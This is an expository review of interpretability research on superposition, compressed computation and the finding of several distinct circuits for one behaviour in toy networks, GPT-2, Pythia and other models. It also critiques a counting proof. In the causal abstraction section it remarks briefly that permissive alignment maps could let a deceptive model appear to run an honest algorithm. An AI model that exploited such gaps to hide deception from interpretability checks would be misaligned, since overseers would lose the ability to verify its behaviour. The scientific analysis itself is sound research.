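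The most closely examined case is a network first described in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). It had 50 hidden neurons and was trained to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. A fixed random matrix embedded the features in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and its transpose read the results back out. The obvious solution gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50 features. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution and used combinations of neurons for each feature, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

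Braun and colleagues were unsure whether this was computation in superposition, because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should. They called it compressed computation instead.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the embedding. The 100 random directions overlap slightly, so the residual stream returns each feature mixed with small amounts of the others. The hidden layer can lower the loss by correcting this mixture. Its real target is

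y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M comes from the overlaps. Mx is linear, so fitting it well is no evidence that the network computes 100 nonlinear functions.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared for sparse inputs. When they trained a network with the mixing term and then continued without it, the loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution. Up to a point, a larger M gave a larger advantage. The neurons' weights lay mostly along the 50 strongest directions of the mixing. Weights built from M alone reproduced the general pattern but not the full advantage, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the curves came from single training runs.

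In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing term, and changed the loss. The network still learned half of the 100 features and ignored the rest when trained on the usual squared error, but it learned all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.

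The exponent applied to the errors affects whether sharing neurons gives a lower loss. Suppose a network can either leave errors of 0 and 1 on two features or share its neurons and leave an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so squared error favours ignoring one feature. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, which favours sharing. In the actual network, every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly over the features.

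Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. The output weights nearly invert the input weights. To test whether the combination of neurons identifies the feature, they took the activation values produced by one feature and placed them on another feature's neurons. The strongest output was the second feature for every pair they tested. Removing one neuron from such a network would weaken about 11 features, each by very roughly a fifth.

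The result is good evidence that training can find shared computation, although the outputs are only about 81% as large as they should be. Interference explains why, because smaller outputs also leak less into the features that are off. Even with this shortfall, the trained network's loss was only about 1/28 of the obvious solution's.

But this network has only one hidden layer, and in *Circuits in Superposition 2* the largest error first appears in the second. One of the post's authors trained one-layer toy models and found that each circuit was confined to a few neurons only when the inputs contained added noise, which imitates the errors of earlier layers. Those experiments were preliminary and used squared error, so how circuits come to share neurons when deeper networks are trained is still an open question.

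The particular combination of neurons used for each feature seems to matter little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the learned combinations with designed ones in which every feature had five neurons and the overlaps were small. With weights set by only three adjustable numbers, the loss was 1.12 times that of the trained network. It was 1.13 times when they simplified the weights in the same way but kept the learned combinations. Two networks could therefore do the same task equally well with different neurons for each feature. Within either network, the weights still determine which neurons each feature uses, and researchers can check this by experiment.

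## Evidence that one behaviour has several circuits

Researchers who have searched a trained network for a second circuit behind the same behaviour have usually found one, whether in toy networks, GPT-2 or newer language models. It is harder to tell whether the extra circuits are separate mechanisms, because some share a small part that produces most of the behaviour and others only look different.

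### Small networks, with every candidate checked

Méloux and colleagues trained multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR. They kept the networks small enough to test every candidate explanation and count all those that passed. They tried both of the usual ways of explaining a network. One is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes. The other is to start with an algorithm and then search the network's activations for a place where it might be running.

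Neither approach gave a unique answer:

- Several circuits reproduced the network's outputs without a single error.
- One circuit could have several consistent readings. The five-neuron XOR circuit described earlier had 24.
- Several algorithms passed the causal tests for being the one that the network runs.
- One algorithm could match several different subspaces of the same network's activations.

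According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

In a network built by hand to compute XOR, the number of perfect circuits grows quickly as neurons are duplicated. XOR needs only two hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The output is the first minus twice the second, and anything above 0 counts as a 1. Duplicating both neurons and halving their output weights leaves the output unchanged. A circuit here is a subset of the resulting four neurons, with the others set to zero. It gets all four inputs right if it keeps at least one copy of the first neuron and at least as many copies of the second as of the first. Seven of the 16 subsets do so, and some pairs of them share no neurons. With three copies of each neuron there are 34 perfect circuits, and with four copies there are 147.

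Anyone who read this network's weights would conclude that it has one algorithm and some spare components. Counting circuits can therefore make a network look more ambiguous than it is.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* follows up on Méloux and colleagues' work by varying how such networks are built and trained. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, as expected from the copied neurons. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness, which suggests they are not a reliable way to get one circuit per task. Task complexity was a strong predictor. As tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, while the number of redundant circuits grew.

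### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2

GPT-2's computation graph is far too large for this kind of exhaustive search. The version that Chen and colleagues used has about 32,500 edges. They looked for sheaves, which are circuits that still perform the task with everything outside them set to zero. After finding one, they penalised the edges it used and searched again.

They started from DiscoGP, an existing method that can remove both edges and individual weights, but they used it only to remove edges. Each edge *e* has an adjustable number lₑ. A function σ turns this number into something like the probability of keeping the edge. Training adjusts the numbers to meet three demands. The sheaf should give the right answers, it should be sparse, and the rest of the network should fail at the task without it. Chen and colleagues added a fourth term:

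L = L_fidelity + λₛL_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λₒL_overlap

The sparsity term is the mean of σ(lₑ) over all edges in the graph. The overlap term sums σ(lₑ) over only the edges that earlier sheaves used, but divides by the same total number of edges. The penalty for keeping an edge is therefore proportional to λₛ if the edge is new and to λₛ + λₒ if an earlier sheaf used it. The search will reuse an edge only if avoiding it would increase the loss more, through lower accuracy or extra edges.

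On indirect object identification, this produced two sheaves, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289, that both chose the right name 100% of the time. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that belonged to either, an intersection over union (IoU) of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is small but roughly double the chance level, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

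The two sheaves are also less independent than the overlap suggests. Removing the first sheaf from the model leaves 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others, but the model's accuracy drops to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. If the second sheaf were a fully separate mechanism, one might expect the model to keep answering correctly. Perhaps neither sheaf can work without the 96 shared edges, or perhaps the 30,000 other edges disrupt the second sheaf once the first is gone.

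Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The sheaves averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20 sheaves. Without the penalty, when the runs differed only in their random starting points, the sheaves still had only 20 of 6,560 edges in common. The same method found pairs of accurate sheaves for eight other benchmarks, most of them tests of English grammar, with IoUs between 5% and 11%.

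Chen and colleagues' 20 sheaves seem to have a common core. All 20 contain the same 11 edges, out of 7,382. Chen and colleagues call this shared structure negligible, but if the edges of 20 sheaves this size had been chosen at random, almost certainly no edge would have appeared in all of them. The 11 edges also perform the task with over 90% accuracy when everything else is set to zero.

Other discovery methods also gave different circuits for the same task:

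- ACDC goes through the edges one by one and removes those that barely affect the output. Its result depended on the order in which it visited the attention heads within a layer, which is arbitrary. With interchange ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 of these appeared in every run.
- EAP estimates each edge's importance from gradients. Its circuits changed when Chen and colleagues replaced only the names in the sentences, which should make no difference to the task.
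- Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep much as DiscoGP does, gave different circuits from different random seeds, though how different depended heavily on the loss.

The ACDC result is the mildest of these, since about half of an average circuit survived every change of order.

### The three-edge sheaf

Chen and colleagues next searched the 11-edge core for the smallest part that still worked. They found three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time with everything else set to zero:

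1. from the input to the first MLP
2. from the first MLP to the value input of attention head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero)
3. from that head to the output

The wiring suggests how this works. An attention head's query and key determine which tokens it attends to, and its value determines what it copies from them. No edge reaches the query or key here, so the head should attend to all tokens about equally. It can then respond to which words the sentence contains and how often, but hardly to their order. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John appears twice and Mary once. Wang and colleagues had already classed head 10.7 among the heads that lower the scores of names they attend to, so it would lower John's score more than Mary's, leaving Mary ahead.

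If that is right, the three-edge sheaf solves the task by counting names, whereas the 26-head circuit detects the repeated name and steers attention away from it. A sheaf that performs a task in isolation may therefore use a shortcut that plays little part in the full model.

Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the full model, leaving all the other edges in place:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
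|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model can still do the task without any one of these edges, but removing any two seems to break it. An accuracy of 31% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model tends to prefer the wrong name. It is hard to explain why accuracy falls from 99.8% to 31.6% when the second edge is removed after the third. Once the third edge is gone, head 10.7 can influence the answer only through the few components that come after it, so removing the second edge as well should make little difference.

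When Chen and colleagues barred all three edges from the search, DiscoGP could no longer find a sheaf with more than 80% accuracy. They then split the sentences into those that begin "Mary and John" and those that begin "John and Mary", with John giving the drink in both. For each group separately, DiscoGP found accurate, sparse sheaves that used none of the three edges, so the first result does not prove that the edges form an essential core.

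So the core is essential only if the two word orders count as one task. Most discovery methods assume that their examples form a single task. As *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out, they average each edge's importance over all the examples and return a single circuit, without checking whether the model handles the examples in the same way. If the model handles them differently, the result may be a blend of two circuits, or only the part they share.

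### Small groups of neurons

Yavuz worked with neurons instead of edges, testing every subset of a group of 12 in the riddle experiment described earlier. An intervention flipped the answer if the model then preferred the intermediate step, such as Simba, to the right answer, Scar. The results varied between the three models:

| Model | Riddles flipped by all 12 neurons | Riddles flipped by two subsets with no neuron in common | Median size of the smallest subset that flips a riddle |
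|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 2 |

Groups of 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. The chosen groups also worked on rephrasings of the same riddle but had little effect on other riddles.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, which is the raw score of the right answer minus that of the intermediate step. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 riddles with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this finding is exploratory.

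Such a pattern is to be expected because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must share at least six. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, but only the riddle with the smaller margin appears to have several circuits. Some of the disjoint subsets in Yavuz's data may likewise be different ways of reaching a threshold rather than different mechanisms.

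Part of the effect also came from simply disrupting the neurons. When Yavuz overwrote the same neurons with activations from an unrelated riddle, the typical loss was still 85% to 92% of the margin, depending on the model.

A separate experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, shows that such groups can be misleading. The model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered its margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. For eight of the ten questions, disjoint subsets of the 12 could each produce half of the group's effect. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed, because the activations were nearly constant across questions. The neurons gave the model a steady signal that it needed, but there was no sign that they carried information specific to Paris.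 Without the replacement test, a researcher could have mistaken the disjoint subsets for several circuits that each recall the capital of France.

### Different circuits, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits that look different also work differently. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a meaningless sequence. Each input contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers made separate datasets from rare, common and intermediate words. They ran ACDC three times on each dataset in five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

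The circuits for rare words were larger and used different edges from those for common words, but this doesn't show that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. The edges specific to one dataset also improved performance on the others, and activations from one dataset could stand in for those from another. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most datasets were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs of ACDC on words of the same frequency also gave different circuits, so the variety comes largely from which of several dispensable edges it happens to keep.

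A finding of no difference is convincing only if the circuit tests could have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same circuit tests detected the difference.

The result also depended on scoring each circuit strictly. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of a component in the circuit, even if the discovery method selected only one of them. In this study, keeping them all raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points and hid that different circuits were interchangeable.

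These tests treat each edge as a unit, so they could miss two computations that send different features along the same edge. They still weaken the inference that circuits are separate mechanisms because they share few edges. Chen and colleagues compared the edges, layers and accuracy of their sheaves, but two sheaves could share no edges and still pass the same information along parallel routes.

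### One network, several algorithms

A network might also match several algorithms at once. The main tool for testing such matches is causal abstraction, which compares what happens when researchers intervene on the network with what happens when they make the corresponding change to the algorithm. The test works like this:

1. Write the algorithm as a small graph of variables.
2. Choose the part of the network's activations that is supposed to hold one of the variables.
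3. Run the network on one input, but replace that part with its value from a second input. This is an interchange intervention.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, and check whether the two give the same answer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, applied this test to indirect object identification. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the giver is the second person, so the answer is Juana. If the variable's value is replaced with its value from a sentence in which the first person gives, the algorithm answers Kristi. A network that runs this algorithm should make the same switch, even though Kristi is still the giver in its input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions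 on which the network and the algorithm agree.

It is hard to choose which part of the activations to swap. Researchers don't expect the variable to fit neatly into a few neurons, so distributed alignment search learns an invertible map φ from the activations to new coordinates. Researchers swap some of these coordinates between inputs, then use the inverse of φ to convert the result back into activations. If they restrict φ to rotations, they assume that the network represents the variable along linear directions. But the definition of causal abstraction allows φ to be any invertible function.

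Sutter and colleagues proved that without limits on φ, the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, provided that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer
- in every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output
- the network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables

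The conditions suggest how the map φ can run the algorithm in place of the network. Every activation vector belongs to exactly one input, so φ can in effect identify the input, compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and store it in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, φ's inverse can return an activation vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues call this extreme overfitting.

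They also found that flexible maps can be learned in practice. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest had learned indirect object identification. With a flexible enough map, the algorithm perfectly matched even models with random weights, and the map did better on these than on the small trained models. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A perfect score in this test therefore does not show that a network runs the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

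Linear maps, by contrast, scored higher as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. This favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned some of the task too. Some concepts also do not seem to lie along linear directions, so a linear map would miss them. Researchers therefore have to choose between a test that assumes the network stores information linearly and one that almost anything passes.

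Testing the map on new inputs partly addresses this problem. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. An account of how a model picks the right name should work for names the map has not seen, so this test can detect a map that has memorised its training examples, but it cannot show that only one algorithm would pass.

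Méloux and colleagues had hoped that applying causal abstraction more strictly might single out one explanation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that how strict causal abstraction is depends on which maps are allowed. If a developer could choose any map, a model that deceives people could appear to run an honest algorithm, as long as the model and the algorithm gave the same answers on the tested task.

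### Comparing families of implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that many circuits can implement the same algorithm and that many algorithms can describe the same circuit. They therefore compare algorithms by their full sets of implementations, meaning all the circuits that each algorithm correctly describes. Two algorithms are equivalent if these sets are the same. Researchers can then ask whether two models work in the same way without first describing how either one works.

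Their procedure makes variants of each of the two models by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. If the two models work alike, this should happen about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva compared transformers that they had programmed to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 implementations of each. Models with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On indirect object identification, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and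 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

The paper also proves bounds that connect algorithms, circuits and representations. Let *D* be the distance between two algorithms' families of implementations and *r* the distance between two models' activations, measured by how badly a linear map turns one into the other. Then

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + s and D ≥ (r − s′)/(c + 1).

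Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same algorithm, *c* measures how much a small change in a circuit can change the activations, and *s* and *s*′ allow for approximation errors and differences between the models' outputs. If two models have very different activations, their algorithms therefore can't be closely equivalent unless *c* or the errors are large.

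The other direction is weaker. If two models have identical activations and there are no errors, but each algorithm's implementations can be up to 5 units apart, the upper bound guarantees only that the two families are within 10 units of each other. A vague algorithm such as "gives the right answer" describes every circuit that solves the task, so its implementations can be very far apart and similar activations guarantee almost nothing. Sun and Toneva cite Sutter and colleagues' theorem as showing that the same happens when every alignment map is allowed.

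The bounds do not identify a unique circuit or algorithm for a model, and the procedure needs a circuit to start from. For indirect object identification, Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering components outside previously published circuits. If a model has other circuits for the task, some of the altered components may belong to them, so the score could depend on the starting circuit.

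## Whether superposition explains the several circuits

Chen and colleagues attribute the many circuits they found to superposition. Their Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis holds that for any given task, a language model contains several faithful circuits with few edges in common. They call this a direct consequence of "linear superposition in high-dimensional representations" and offer a proof. But the proof has a serious gap, and it does not use overlapping feature directions. There is more evidence for explaining the several circuits by spare components and undemanding tests.

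### The argument from counting

The proof treats each edge as adding a fixed amount to the model's output. Suppose four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. The edges that add 1 and 4 form one circuit, and the edges that add 2 and 3 form another. The two circuits share no edges, but both produce a difference of 5. With thousands of edges, such coincidences become hard to avoid, because there are far more subsets of edges than outputs anyone would want to tell apart.

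In more detail, the argument runs as follows:

1. Pick some test prompts and list the output values that matter, *D* in total. Each edge has an effect on each of these values.
2. Assume that effects add up, so a circuit's output depends only on the sum of its edges' effects, apart from a small error.
3. Divide the space of possible outputs into cells of width δ. If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must land in the same cell, so their outputs differ by at most δ.
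4. Use the model's margin, γ, which is the lead of its top answer over the runner-up. If every logit moves by less than γ/2, the top answer stays the same. For example, an answer that leads by 5 to 3 keeps its lead as long as neither number changes by 1 or more.

The main theorem assumes, but does not prove, that matching circuits exist, meaning two sets of edges with low overlap and nearly equal effects. The lemmas that follow prove that such sets exist, but only under a counting condition.

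The second step is also a strong assumption. Effects may roughly add up when a researcher changes a small part of a model. In Yavuz's riddle experiments, a scaled sum of single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation among subsets of 12 neurons, though a subset typically had about a fifth less effect than the sum of its neurons' separate effects. But a sheaf removes about 97% of the model's edges, which takes it far from the full model that the approximation starts from. The proof also leaves out the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the sum.

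### What the count guarantees

Let *N* be the number of circuits with *s* edges, *K* the number of cells, and *V* the number of circuits that overlap too much with any given one. The lemmas guarantee a matching pair with low overlap if

N/K > 1 + V, where K = (2sB/δ + 1)^D.

Here *B* is the largest effect that any edge has on any output value. A sum of *s* effects lies between −sB and sB, so there are about 2sB/δ cells for each of the *D* values.

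The numbers for GPT-2 small are roughly *E* = 32,500 edges in total and *s* = 1,000 edges per circuit, with an IoU of at most 4.1%:

- There are about 10¹⁹³⁷ circuits of this size.
- Two of them can share at most 78 edges, because 78/(2,000 − 78) is 4.06% and 79/(2,000 − 79) is 4.11%.
- Two random circuits share 1,000²/32,500, or about 31 edges, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The chance that they share 79 or more is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so V/N is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴.
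- The condition therefore requires *K* to be below about 4 × 10¹³.
- If no edge can move an output value by more than the tolerance, so that B = δ, then K = 2,001^D. This is 1.6 × 10¹³ for *D* = 4 and 3.2 × 10¹⁶ for *D* = 5.

So the guarantee covers four output values, enough for the logit difference on four sentences or the separate logits of two names on two sentences. It does not cover even one sentence if the circuits must match on GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If edges are weaker, with B = δ/100, the limit rises only to ten values.

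Chen and colleagues also define *E* differently in their lemmas than in their experiments. In the lemmas, they count one edge per attention head and one per MLP. GPT-2 small then has only 156 edges, so a circuit can't have 1,000. A five-edge circuit would have about the same density as the sheaves. For circuits of that size, *K* would have to be below 6.6, but a single output value already needs 11 cells when B = δ.

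The counting argument becomes much stronger if we delete the edges shared by two circuits with matching sums. This subtracts the same amount from both sums, so the two remaining sets of edges still have matching sums but no longer overlap. *N* then only needs to exceed *K*, which allows up to 586 output values with the original 32,500 edges. But each remaining set could be very small, perhaps a single edge, and neither is guaranteed to be able to perform the task.

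### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with the model

The same problem affects the original proof. The counting argument shows that two circuits give nearly the same output as each other, but a faithful circuit has to give nearly the same output as the full model.

Suppose five edges add −1, −2, −3, −4 and 12 to the logit difference. The full model's difference is 2, so it picks the right name. The edges that add −1 and −4 form one circuit, and the edges that add −2 and −3 form another. The two circuits share no edges and both give −5, so they agree perfectly with each other but pick the wrong name.

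Chen and colleagues' bound on the difference between the two circuits follows from the earlier steps, but their similar bound on the difference between each circuit and the full model does not. The theorem's assumption that a pruned model's logits stay within δ of the full model's would fill this gap. But that assumption already makes both circuits faithful, so the matching sums are not needed to show that they are. Read literally, the assumption applies to every circuit, including one with no edges.

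The gap matters because most circuits probably cannot do the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each circuit the discovery method found outperformed all 100 random sets of edges of the same size. A pair of circuits found by counting could easily both fail in the same way.

The counting argument would work if it started from circuits known to be faithful. By the figures above, if more than about one in 4 × 10¹³ of all 1,000-edge circuits were faithful, some pair of them would have to share 78 edges or fewer. Nobody knows what fraction is faithful, and random sampling could not detect one that small. This casts doubt on the proof's explanation of the sheaves that Chen and colleagues found by experiment, but not on the sheaves themselves.

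### What "superposition" means in the proof

The counting condition depends on the number of edges, the size of the circuits, the strength of the effects, the tolerance and the number of output values, but not on the number of features or the angles between their directions. The proof seems to rely on superposition in the physics sense, which means that separate effects add up. Components add their outputs to the residual stream in every transformer, so the argument would apply equally well to one with fewer features than dimensions and all of its features at right angles.

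High dimension does not help either. The counting gets easier with more edges, but each additional output value makes a match harder to guarantee.

Superposition could still produce several circuits in a different way, by spreading a function over many neurons. In the earlier example with 30 neurons and ten features, the gate for "A and B" averages four neurons that it shares with other gates. When two features are active, the gate's reading is 1 if they are A and B, and at most 0.25 otherwise. If the cut-off is 0.4, any two of the four neurons are enough, because they give a reading of 0.5. Two circuits with no neuron in common can then both compute "A and B". Four exact copies of a dedicated neuron would also allow two such circuits without superposition, so redundancy produces the several circuits in both cases.

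### Backup heads and self-repair

Redundancy in language models is well documented. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification included backup heads, which take over when the main name mover heads are disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported similar behavior in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 7B, where disabling one attention layer caused another to increase its effect and compensate. DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore cannot be the general explanation for backups, though Wang and colleagues had suspected it was the cause. It is still puzzling that a model has protection against damage that does not occur in normal use.

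Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of one narrow task. Later components made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. They identified two contributing mechanisms. One is LayerNorm, the normalisation step before the output. If removing a head makes the residual vector shorter, LayerNorm scales up what remains. The other is a small set of neurons that normally cancel part of what the head writes and cancel less when the head is gone. Neither mechanism depends in any obvious way on features outnumbering dimensions, and Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that LayerNorm's rescaling is absent.

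Chen and colleagues reply that backups cannot explain their results. Backup heads are mostly inactive until something else fails, whereas the researchers describe their sheaves as "present and active during standard model operation". Their experiments do not establish this, because they test a sheaf by setting everything outside it to zero, which is the sort of damage that activates backups. A sheaf that works under these conditions might do little in the intact model. And as described earlier, the model does not fall back on one sheaf when the other is removed.

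To show that two mechanisms operate side by side, researchers would have to disable each one separately and then both together, and also check that each carries relevant information in an undamaged run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes a similar point by distinguishing three reasons why discovered circuits vary:

- The discovery method is unstable and returns different edges from run to run.
- Several minimal circuits perform the same function, and the method finds one of them.
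- The model has several independent pathways.

The paper's results directly support only the first two reasons. In Pythia-1.4B, 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs on words of the same frequency, although each circuit worked about equally well on the other runs' data. When a second method ranked the edges by importance, those found for only one word frequency were mostly near or below the cut-off, so small changes in the data could determine which of them were included. The third reason remains possible, but according to the paper, only targeted ablation of multiple circuits could give evidence for it specifically.

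### How much the test demands

Many circuits will pass an undemanding test. For indirect object identification, a circuit only has to score one name higher than another, whereas the full model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Chen and colleagues compared these two standards using Edge Pruning and ran ACDC with two kinds of ablation.

| Method and setting | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every run | Edges in any run |
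|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, must give the right name | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| Edge Pruning, must match the full output distribution | 499 | 226 | 787 |
| ACDC, interchange ablation | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |

When Edge Pruning had to match the full distribution, the lowest IoU between any two runs rose from 0.064 to 0.340. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, but random circuits of either size would have an IoU below 0.01. On a task about completing Python documentation, the lowest IoU rose from 0.109 to 0.344.

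Chen and colleagues instead think that matching the whole distribution forces circuits to keep edges unrelated to the task, which makes the method look more stable than it is. That may be right if the question is only how the model chooses between two names. But a researcher who wants to know how the model processes these sentences needs the stricter standard of matching the whole distribution, and by that standard there is considerably more agreement. Their own counting argument gives reason to expect this, because matching more output values leaves fewer circuits to choose from.

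The search also affects the overlap. Chen and colleagues' pair of sheaves with an IoU of 4.1% came from a search that penalised shared edges, so that figure shows how different two accurate sheaves can be rather than how different they usually are. Without the penalty, a pair of accurate sheaves from different random seeds had an IoU of 18.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random sets of edges.

Stricter tests reduce the ambiguity but don't remove it, since an IoU of 0.34 is far from 1. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post from a series on choosing between rival circuits, reports that counterfactual tests resolved more than observation or intervention alone but left it unclear which edges belong to the circuit.

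The choice of ablation matters too. At the same pruning threshold, ACDC's circuits were about six times as large with zero ablation as with interchange ablation. With zero ablation, 4% of all the edges found appeared in every run, compared with 29% with interchange ablation. One likely reason is that zero ablation deletes constant signals that later components depend on, so a circuit has to include edges that supply them. If many edges can do this, runs will differ in which ones they keep.

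In another example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took the edges common to all word frequencies in Pythia-1.4B and added those found for only one frequency. This raised accuracy on that frequency by 76 percentage points when the missing edges were replaced with activations from altered inputs, by 14 points when they were replaced with average activations, and by 0.4 points when they were replaced with zeros. The model was the same in all three cases, so superposition inside it cannot explain the difference.

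### Edges, nodes and neurons

How similar two circuits look also depends on whether one compares their edges or their nodes. The two sheaves that share 4.1% of their edges have a node IoU of 64.2%. Much of this node overlap would be expected by chance, because each sheaf contains about 70% of all nodes, and random sets of those sizes would have an IoU of about 54%. Still, the sheaves differ much more in how they connect components than in which components they use.

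Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared whole components with individual MLP neurons across six tasks and five models. They extracted a circuit for every example of a task and defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of them. With EAP-IG, a method that estimates importance from gradients, they found opposite patterns:

| | Attention heads and MLPs | MLP neurons |
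|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Researchers could conclude that a task has one stable circuit if they study components, or that nearly every example has its own if they study neurons. A second method, RelP, showed the same broad contrast but selected different parts. At the component level, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

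Li and Subramani suggest superposition as one possible reason why tasks share components. If a component holds many features, two tasks can both need it while using different features in it. But this can also happen without superposition, because an MLP has thousands of neurons and two tasks could use different ones. In fact, the neurons that recurred within each task hardly overlapped between tasks, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark.

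They also suggest that some components are general-purpose. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, which carries little information about any particular task.

### Tasks that combine several subtasks

Some of the variation may also come from treating several tasks as one. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each indirect object sentence and found that the circuits fell into families by sentence template. The same attention head could keep its general role while carrying different signals in different families. Different mixtures of templates could therefore give different circuits.

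This explains some variation between datasets, but it cannot explain why a method finds many circuits for one fixed dataset. Combining subtasks may hide alternatives, because a circuit then has to handle all of them. Chen and colleagues' three-edge core looked indispensable only when the two word orders counted as one task. Consistent with this, the small Boolean networks in *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* had more redundant circuits on simpler tasks.

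### An experiment that would isolate superposition

Researchers could find out how much superposition contributes by varying the number of features in a small network while keeping its width fixed. For each feature, they would count the circuits that reproduce its function, using the same ablation and tolerance throughout. The networks would need to be simple enough to know the true mechanism and check every candidate circuit.

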